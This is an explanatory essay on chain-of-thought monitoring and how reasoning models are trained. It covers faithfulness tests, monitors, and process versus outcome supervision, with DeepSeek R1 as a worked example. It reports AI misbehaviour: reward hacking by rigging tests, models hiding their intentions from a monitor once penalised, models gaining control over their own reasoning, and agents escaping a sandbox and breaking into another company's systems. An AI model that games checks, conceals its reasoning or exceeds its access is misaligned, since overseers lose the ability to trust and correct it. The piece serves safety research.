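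Andresen describes readable reasoning as something researchers got "for free, as a side effect of the architecture". MIRI had tried to pay for it, and one advantage of its more expensive method was that a model trained to imitate an author's thoughts is corrected towards human writing at every step. A model rewarded only for its answers starts out writing as people do, because it learned from their text, but Andresen points out that the correctness of its answer doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the reasoning.

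## Externalized reasoning oversight: its three conditions and how they have fared

Anyone who uses a chain of thought as a safety check needs to know how far to trust it. Lanham took up this problem on 3 August 2022, two years before o1. Her externalized reasoning oversight was meant to catch, for instance, a model that plans to deceive people or to gain power as a means to some other goal.

Step-by-step prompting was already well known. Lanham cited the papers on it and noted that such methods had recently achieved the best result yet, 50.3 percent, on MATH, a set of competition problems. She therefore anticipated the use of written reasoning for safety, and several of the difficulties it has run into, rather than written reasoning itself.

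### What Lanham proposed

The plan works only if researchers have tests that show whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, developers can build models that pass those tests, and a person or program checks the reasoning and acts on the result.

Lanham admitted that her idea of authenticity was vague, since she meant it to cover whatever it takes to be confident that unacceptable reasoning could not go unnoticed. A commenter from Ought proposed a more precise definition, in which reasoning is authentic if people can read it, if it is complete and if it actually caused the conclusion. Researchers can test part of this by changing the text. If they alter a step and the answer stays the same, the step may have played no part. Lanham kept her list of tests in a separate document behind a simple puzzle so that web scrapers would not collect it as training data for future models.

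She had two ideas for building authentic models. The first was to use a network with fewer layers, which can do less work internally between one token and the next and so should depend more on what it writes. The second was to train another network to predict the answer from the model's internal activations while the model is still reasoning, then train the model to make those predictions fail. The model would then settle less of the answer internally in advance and need the text more. She considered both ideas sketches, and added that authentic models would have to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones to serve as a safe alternative.

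An automated monitor, perhaps much simpler than the model, could read the reasoning before the model acts, then block the action and raise an alarm if it found a problem. Developers could also reward the model for reasoning that people approve of. Lanham warned that such rewards could push the model to disguise its reasoning, and that developers should watch for messages hidden in innocent-looking text. In June of that year, Yudkowsky had warned about training against any detector of bad thoughts.

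### What readers objected

One reader thought a monitor looking for harmful intent would miss harm that the AI system didn't intend. People usually drive species to extinction without wanting to, by clearing forests or spraying pesticides for other reasons. An AI system that builds a new kind of power station might harm people in the same way, and its reasoning would contain no thought of harming anyone. To raise an alarm, the monitor would have to work out the effects of a very complicated plan by itself. Developers could make the model ask whether its plans will kill people, but they would also have to think of every other question of that kind in advance.

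Lanham replied that her plan was meant to prevent a different failure, in which the model reasons in ways that people would reject, and that other dangers would remain even if it succeeded completely. The objection identifies a limit of the plan but doesn't refute it. The coding teams whose program sent sepsis patients home are a small example of the reader's point. Most of the agents never checked what the program would do to patients, so a monitor looking for bad intentions would have found little.

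Another reader predicted that if developers trained a model on whether its conclusions were correct, its reasoning would drift away from human language, because the model would gain by packing more into each token and by expressing concepts that people have no words for. The reader also predicted that penalising unhuman text would only make the reasoning look human. These predictions came two years before OpenAI and DeepSeek published models trained in roughly this way.

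The same reader expected readable reasoning to reduce performance, because many decisions are easier to make than to justify. Someone else agreed but thought the approach could still work in fields like mathematics and programming, which are unusually easy to put into words, and that success there might be enough to transform the economy. Reasoning models first excelled in these same fields.

To confirm that the text reflects all of a model's thinking, a researcher would have to know what happens inside the network, and one commenter also asked whether this was any easier than understanding the network directly. Another pointed out that people rationalise even in private, inventing acceptable reasons for decisions they have already made, and saw nothing to stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham hoped that good tests would catch this.

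### Testing whether the text is authentic

Her tests appeared in 2023, after she had joined Anthropic. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes four of them in its textbook. The first two cut the reasoning short and insert mistakes into it, and Anthropic also used them in its comparison of separate contexts. The third replaces all of the reasoning with dots, much as Wei's team had done. The fourth rewords the beginning of the reasoning, and if the answer gets worse, the model may have stored information in its choice of words. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports mixed results. Models sometimes ignored their reasoning and sometimes relied on it, depending on the task and the size of the model.

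Whereas those models reasoned when prompted, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models trained to reason. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 test questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and R1 in 39 percent, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for picking wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention using the hints.

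Omitting a hint is a different failure from inventing a reason, and only the second clearly deceives the reader. Exame also describes a July 2026 reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Korbak and colleagues have a broader reservation about tests of this kind, because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything. The tests therefore measure whether a model tends to write down what influenced it, not whether it needs to write in order to reach its answer. A long, dangerous task might require the model to write out its reasoning, and in that case the low scores would exaggerate the problem.

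Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in ordinary use. For example, a model might be asked whether one river is longer than another and, in a separate conversation, whether it is shorter. If it answers yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments cannot be the real reason. Reasoning models generally did better than others on such checks but were not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites another comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only one kind of hint, the user's own opinion.

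These tests can show that a model is not using its written reasoning, or that the reasoning leaves out something important, but none can show that the reasoning is complete. Completeness is the part of authenticity that matters most for a safety check.

### Models that have to write

The transformer's limits already force models to write out long chains of dependent steps, so developers did not need to make networks shallower to get models that depend on their text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to write out its thoughts even when it doesn't need to. Necessity is a more reliable basis for monitoring, because further training can change a model's tendencies.

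Training on answers also helped in one respect. Training pushes an ordinary language model to look helpful and harmless in everything it writes, including the reasoning it produces when prompted to think step by step. A reasoning model is rewarded for its final answer, so its chain of thought faces no direct pressure to look good, and the model can openly state there that it means to cheat. Readers of Lanham's post had expected this kind of training to spoil the chain of thought.

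The necessity condition weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured how fast this is happening in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of tasks and stopped them from writing any reasoning before they answered. They estimated how long a person would need for each question, then found the length at which each model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this is about three minutes. The length has doubled about once a year, though the 95 percent interval for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the length will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

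Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. It is probably too little to make a long-term plan to gain power or conspire with other copies of itself. They measured what models could do without visible reasoning, and do not claim that models are doing it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated some of the human times.

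OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have moved well ahead of this trend. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation from September 2026, discusses a measurement by the British government's AI Security Institute. Astra reached about 30 minutes on mathematics questions without written reasoning, compared with the five to nine minutes its general ability suggested. The institute cautioned that the figure may be too high because some of the questions may have been in the training data.

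One suspected cause is a change to the architecture. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI adopted recurrent depth, which lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token. OpenAI said that Astra used only a little recurrent depth, that the harm to monitoring was minimal, and that the decline came from greater capability. Several OpenAI researchers had been worried about the change. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of them, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the lead authors of the 2025 paper on monitoring. It said the dismissals were for mishandling sensitive information and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which the three dispute.

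In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reported that models get better at reasoning without text as they get better at predicting text in initial training, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. If OpenAI is right, greater capability weakens the condition that Lanham wanted developers to create, even when nobody intends it.

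Developers could slow this down by using smaller models that reason at greater length. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, earlier OpenAI research showed that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing to answer. Lanham had worried that authentic models would be less capable, but the drawback here is the extra time and money for a company that handles millions of requests.

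### Chains of thought that stop making sense

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still write something nobody can follow. In 2025, a researcher gave 14 models a set of graduate-level science questions and had their reasoning graded for readability. Ten were reasoning models, and all of these except six versions of Claude sometimes produced reasoning that was very hard to read, then returned to normal language for the answer. In one chain about a chemical reaction, the model went from sensible remarks about benzene to phrases like "sulfuric Isaac" before giving its result. The reasoning was usually clear at the start and became harder to read as it went on. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, an ordinary model that almost never did this, so the later training is the likely cause.

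The researcher next tested whether the unreadable passages help the model reach correct answers. He cut off chains of thought from the reasoning model QwQ where they became unreadable and made the model answer from what was left. It gave 36 percent more wrong answers, but the cut also removed any readable text that came later, so part of the loss may come from stopping the model early. He also sampled 100 attempts at each question and found that the average correlation between readability and a right answer was 0.06, which is close to zero. The models do not seem to reason better in unreadable text than in ordinary language.

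The best-known case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The word "overshadow" appeared in its reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as on the web, and was more common in answers to science questions than in tests of deceptive behaviour. Later models have shown milder oddities. In GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, 0.55 percent of the reasoning was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. This was often a foreign word that made sense in an English sentence.

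Researchers disagree about what this means. Some think reinforcement learning on answers causes drift unless developers work against it. They point out that DeepSeek had to correct its first reasoning model for readability. They also found that o3's repetitions came mostly from its later safety training, but that earlier versions had already begun to give familiar words new meanings. On this view, the clear English of other models may result from pressure on the text. For example, Claude's chains are the most readable, and Anthropic had accidentally let the system that scored its models see their reasoning in some training episodes.

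Others regard o3 as an unlucky result of one company's training. They have read many chains from Chinese and American models, some of them more capable than o3, and found nothing as strange. Newer OpenAI models may have inherited o3's habits by training on text it had written. One of these researchers looked closely at DeepSeek's V3.2, which drops verbs and shortens words in its reasoning. The shorthand is probably not the start of a compressed private language, even though DeepSeek rewards the model for keeping its chains short, because it doesn't reduce the token count. "Dog" is a single token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two, and one whole passage came to 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 written out in full. The model's occasional Chinese also contained a typing mistake, a wrong character with the same pronunciation as the right one. People who type Chinese phonetically often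 make this mistake, so the model was probably imitating hurried human notes.

Both sides can explain away evidence against their view. A sceptic complained that if unreadable chains count as evidence of natural drift, and readable ones as evidence of hidden pressure, no observation could count against the theory. The reply was that blaming every unreadable chain on poor training is just as hard to refute. An open record of everything that shaped a strong model's reasoning would help settle the matter, but companies seldom publish one. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the 2022 prediction: training on answers can make reasoning harder to follow, but most of it resembles careful private notes more than an alien language.

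Korbak and colleagues listed this drift among the main threats to monitoring and expected it to grow if developers used much more computing power for this kind of training.

### Reading the reasoning

Lanham's idea of using a simple monitor to oversee a more capable model has worked fairly well. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI study from March 2025 in which the older GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model during that model's training. The advanced model was reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts without doing the work. In one case, it was supposed to write a complicated test function but found that the checks only tested for successful completion, so it wrote a function that always returned "true". In another, it built an empty imitation of a data analysis library and replaced 19 of the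 project's files with dummies until the tests passed. Such plans often appeared in its chain of thought, with phrases like "Let's hack". Monitors did best when they could read this reasoning as well as the actions.

To compare models, OpenAI needed a measure of how well a monitor does. *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases the monitor flags) × (share of good cases it leaves alone)

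A monitor that flags everything catches every bad case but clears no good one, so it scores zero. A monitor that is right 90 percent of the time on both good and bad cases scores 0.81. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for the measure and most of the test data. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

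Monitors like these are now in regular use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed-off computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most uses of its leading models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, simple detectors watch a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents can go through the full record. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the system noticed within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the live internet. These results come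 from the whole system, so they do not show how much the chain of thought contributed.

Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. Exame describes a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. A monitor that reads a plausible explanation may accept an action it would otherwise have questioned, and two models from one family may share blind spots. OpenAI did not explain the result or say how many records the institute had compared, so the size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI had also temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective.

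### Rewarding better thoughts

Lanham's warning about training against the text has held up better than any other part of the proposal. In the March 2025 study, OpenAI penalised the model when the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to leave its intentions out of the text and kept cheating without the monitor detecting it.

Google later observed something similar. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the numbers from the company's full safety report. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent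 more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

In a similar Google run whose penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the faulty run. Even at the end of the faulty run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. The decline was gradual, and someone reading only the text would have taken it for an improvement. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

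Avoiding such penalties does not remove all the pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can affect the reasoning too. If people who rate answers can see the chain of thought, their preferences may influence what the model learns to write there. Monitoring can also have an effect, because when developers use it to find and close loopholes over successive training runs, the loopholes that remain tend to be the ones that models exploit without mentioning them in their reasoning.

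For the same reason, Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that companies show users the whole chain of thought. Users might spot problems, but companies would be tempted to make the text look respectable. OpenAI's decision to keep o1's raw reasoning private may therefore have kept that reasoning useful for monitoring, whatever the company's other motives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not rule out training on the reasoning. Future research may show that guiding a model's steps makes it safer even if the steps become less revealing.

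### Control over the chain of thought

A model that could control what its chain of thought contains could also hide its thoughts without any penalty. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at this. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. Among the 13 models tested, the current leading ones followed the instruction in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of tasks. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* adds that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed 36.1 percent, and that the models followed such instructions much more often in their final answers, at 38 to 69 percent.

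In one case, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning. It used the word, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them improved their control over their reasoning by up to four percentage points. In one open model, control fell more than tenfold over the course of reinforcement learning, which suggested that the usual training of reasoning models makes them worse at disguising their thinking. OpenAI called the results reassuring but did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

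It rose within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Share of instructions followed in the chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. In a simulation of some 54,000 programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI took this as a sign of better behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this evidence relies partly on reading the model's reasoning. Fewer warnings could mean that the model misbehaves less, or that it reveals less.

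The same commentary doubts that greater intelligence explains the whole change, because the drop is much larger than results from earlier models would suggest. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, the opposite of what had happened in the open model in March, and that training on text written by other models can increase it too. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also already very good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew because the test did not exist when Google released the model. *Astra is hard to monitor* also suggests that the training data may be partly responsible, since the web now holds many discussions of how laboratories monitor their models. Lanham had hidden her list of tests to keep models from learning about monitoring in this way.

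A model's control over its reasoning is still only a rough guide to danger. Inc. Russia reports that in some OpenAI tests, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor. The length of the reasoning seems to matter more. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, Zvi writes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that its performance on hard tasks suffers. OpenAI likewise found no sign that Astra can hide long, necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, the kind of hidden message Lanham feared.

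*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this result offers less protection than it seems to. A model that knows its chain of thought is monitored can still use it to work out the harmless-looking details of a harmful plan and leave out their purpose.

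## Rewarding steps or rewarding answers: how reasoning models were trained

What a monitor can learn from a chain of thought depends partly on what the developer rewarded in training. Process and outcome supervision give different feedback when a model reaches the right answer through incorrect steps.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs there are in 14 boxes of six with 7 loose eggs beside them. The right answer is 84 + 7 = 91. The model might write any of these solutions:

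| Solution | First step | Second step | Reward for the answer | Marks for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 × 6 = 84 | 84 + 7 = 91 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 14 × 6 = 74 | 74 + 7 = 91 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| C | 14 × 6 = 84 | 84 + 7 = 81 | 0 | 1, 0 |

In solution B, the model drops a ten in the multiplication and adds an extra ten in the addition. The errors cancel, so outcome supervision gives B the same reward as A, and training makes both mistakes slightly more likely. Solution C gets no reward, so training discourages its correct multiplication along with its faulty addition. Someone marking each step would reject both steps of B and accept the first step of C.

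Errors rarely cancel out like this, so over thousands of problems correct steps still earn more reward than wrong ones. Marking answers also takes far less work than marking steps. A program can compare 91 with the correct answer, but judging the steps requires a person or a model trained to imitate one.

### Ought's case for judging the steps

Ought objected to training on results because results often come too late and a capable system will learn to game the score. In its 2022 essay, it also argued in favor of training on process, because people already trust a great deal of work based on how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the sediment around them, and nobody can look up the true date. Ought thought a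 review of the evidence on iron supplements was similar, since a reader can trust it only if the reviewer searched properly and threw out the weak studies.

The essay compared ways to build a system that answers questions. A developer who supervises outcomes trains one network to go from question to answer. A developer who supervises the process trains separate models to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and condense them, each on human examples of that task alone. OpenAI's WebGPT fell in between, because it had separate parts but learned which queries to write from ratings of its final answers.

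Ought also worried about which abilities would arrive first. Developers can quickly measure whether a video holds someone's attention or a short conversation persuades them, but not whether a policy will work out over thirty years. If AI companies knew only how to train on results, their systems would become good at persuasion long before they could help people govern.

The essay described a race between process-based and outcome-based systems, in which developers are always tempted to tune every part of a system for one overall score. Ought imagined that an advanced process-based system could resist this. One component would propose a change and give reasons, and another would reject the change if it made the system harder to understand. But Ought admitted that this tendency to stay process-based looked much weaker than the tendency to optimize for outcomes.

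*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) explained how judging steps could remove a reason to cheat. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could get more reward by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, the assistant can still change their tastes, but it gets no extra reward for doing so.

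For this to work, the rating must not depend on how the action turns out. In Christiano's 2023 definition, an overseer evaluates an action, perhaps after reading a justification or consulting AI assistants, and the reward depends only on that evaluation. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise the idea, got it mainly from Christiano. The approach is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the model learns to seek approval only for its present step, while the overseer may think as far ahead as she likes.

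### Mathematics problems, 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, the set of grade-school math word problems on which Wei's team had tested chain-of-thought prompting.

One version of the model started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people. In testing, each version wrote 96 solutions to a problem and gave its most common answer.

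The researchers also tried choosing among the 96 solutions with a reward model, a second network that estimates how likely a solution is to be right. They could train it on whether final answers were correct or on the judgements of people who had marked the first serious mistake in each solution. The last column of the table shows how often the model's solution contained a wrong step even though its final answer was correct.

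| Training of the solver | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Wrong step behind a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for answers | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitated human solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewarded for answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Training on answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, with one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But more of its right answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

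The figures for wrong steps are rough, because people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8 percent could be as low as 8 percent if both checkers had to object, or as high as 32 percent if one objection was enough.

The reward model trained only on answers unexpectedly agreed with people's marks for the steps more often (85 percent of the time) than with its own training labels (77 percent), which helps explain why training on answers worked so well. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer and comparing. They warned that this might hold only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other fields a bad step can help, as when an assistant flatters a user to get a better rating.

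The next year, Hunter Lightman's team at OpenAI studied reward models on the harder competition problems in MATH. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes the method. People checked every step of solutions that a model had written, and the reward model was trained to predict their judgments. The team then used it to choose among many candidate solutions. This improved performance by about 8 percent over a reward model trained on final answers, but the checking took a lot of paid work.

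For a controlled comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) replaced human labellers with a large reward model already trained on human labels. This model labelled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Lightman's team then trained new reward models on its labels for each step, on its labels for whole solutions, or on an automatic check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every quantity of data. The team acknowledged that it was unclear which of the other two methods was the fairer baseline. The automatic check is the purer form of outcome supervision, but the MATH dataset probably exaggerates its main weakness, which is that it accepts solutions that are right by luck.

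In 2023 the published evidence favoured judging steps over judging answers. But that evidence came from reward models that chose among finished solutions, and it did not show what would happen if a developer trained a model against such a judge for thousands of rounds.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and described its training in a few sentences, without disclosing what the model was rewarded for. A "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and performance kept rising with more of this training. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

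The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. On problems from the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 51 percent for GPT-4o to 77 percent for o1. People comparing answers to open-ended requests preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on programming and data analysis, but not on some tasks that were mainly about language.

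### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its training method four months later. It first built R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. Developers normally train such a model next on human-written answers. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

A short prompt told the model to think before answering and to put each part between its own markers. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program scored a mathematics answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming questions, it ran the model's code against hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

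In each round the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The training method, called GRPO, scores a response against the others to the same question. If *r* is the response's reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and all have the correct format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method works best on questions the model can solve some of the time.

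DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, or more than five million responses. Its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a single attempt, and to 86.7 percent with a vote among several. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rose from about 55 to 90 percent. Renting the chips for this stage would have cost about $202,000, not counting the base model.

The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and backtrack. Three experts at DeepSeek listed words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "retry". These became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after round 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at round 8,200, which may explain part of that last increase.

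Nobody rewarded these habits directly or showed the model examples of them at this stage. But the base model had been pretrained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's explanation is that this pretraining let the model produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the good ones.

R1-Zero was hard to read and poor at following instructions, so DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

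| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME (%) | Test of following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewarded answers and format | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | Had the base model imitate a few thousand rewritten chains of thought | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, stage 2 | Rewarded answers, format and keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1, stage 3 | Trained on about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
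| R1, stage 4 | Rewarded answers again, then also helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 83.3 |

For the first stage, R1-Zero generated many solutions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 usually uses "I". DeepSeek warned that this vivid style reflects DeepSeek's own design choices and could make users trust the model more than they should.

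After imitating these chains, the model scored 19 points lower on the exam than R1-Zero, a gap DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Rewarding answers then recovered most of the lost points. The third stage used about 600,000 correct solutions from the second-stage model, with hard-to-read ones removed, and about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation.

In the last stage, DeepSeek needed reward models for requests such as creative writing, where no program can grade the answer. It used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 training rounds. When it had trained for longer with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming.

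DeepSeek did not use learned judges for reasoning problems, whether to mark answers or steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training. Ought had expected systems to game measures of outcomes rather than of steps. DeepSeek's experience suggests that using an exact check instead of a learned judge may matter more than whether answers or steps are marked, because models can fool an exact check less easily. DeepSeek's documented example concerned a judge of helpfulness, so it doesn't show that a judge of reasoning steps would fail in the same way.

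Researchers have kept working on judges of individual steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes methods that generate step labels automatically and others that train the judge with formal verification tools, which check a step by strict logical rules. It also proposes replacing the learned judge with exact checks on each part of a program. For agents that act in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and some researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Process supervision then depends on outcomes again, which restores the incentive that Christiano wanted to remove.

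### Leaving the chain of thought alone

Companies now have a safety argument for not rewarding the steps. When OpenAI released o1, the company wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", because it might want to read the model's thoughts for signs of manipulation. OpenAI had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, but did not want to reward it for reasoning that looked acceptable.

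In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalizing a model for bad thoughts taught it to hide them. The researchers counted the penalty as a form of process supervision and recommended that other developers keep some outcome supervision so that models can reason freely. Google took much the same position in its October 2026 account of Gemini 4 Argon.

Ought's advice, which this appears to reverse, was for a system in which people understood and approved each step and no final score conflicted with their judgment. In OpenAI's experiment, cheating still earned the reward. One researcher who had long wanted such experiments concluded that supervising only the process or only the outcome is fairly safe, that developers shouldn't mix the two, and that pure process supervision would not be competitive.

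In practice, companies have mixed the two approaches. DeepSeek showed its helpfulness judge only R1's final summary, to disturb the reasoning as little as possible, but showed its safety judge the reasoning too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the cases at Anthropic. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such training for the earlier Opus 4.

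Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimated that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward system. Developers could also change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. Redwood credited Anthropic with reporting the errors and noted that the company's safety case did not rely much on reading the chain of thought.

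Redwood doubts that these errors are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It guesses that Claude sometimes thinks in the answer itself, where training rewards text that looks good, and that the habit of writing such text spreads to the chain of thought.

### Forecasts from 2023

A little over a year before o1, two people publicly disagreed about where this kind of training would lead. Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, published on 31 July 2023, argued that agents built from language models are an unusually safe way to reach powerful AI. His example was AutoGPT, which has a language model pursue a goal through many small steps. A person would probably approve of each step, so the model's sense of what people find acceptable affects the whole plan. Christiano thought such agents could become as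 useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he doubted companies would keep building agents this way. He thought that if OpenAI wanted a capable agent, it would "just reinforcement learn a bunch" and then add a little structure around the model. He expected the result to be hard to audit. Christiano gave even odds on the question of decomposition, and their exchange contains four other forecasts that can be checked against later events.

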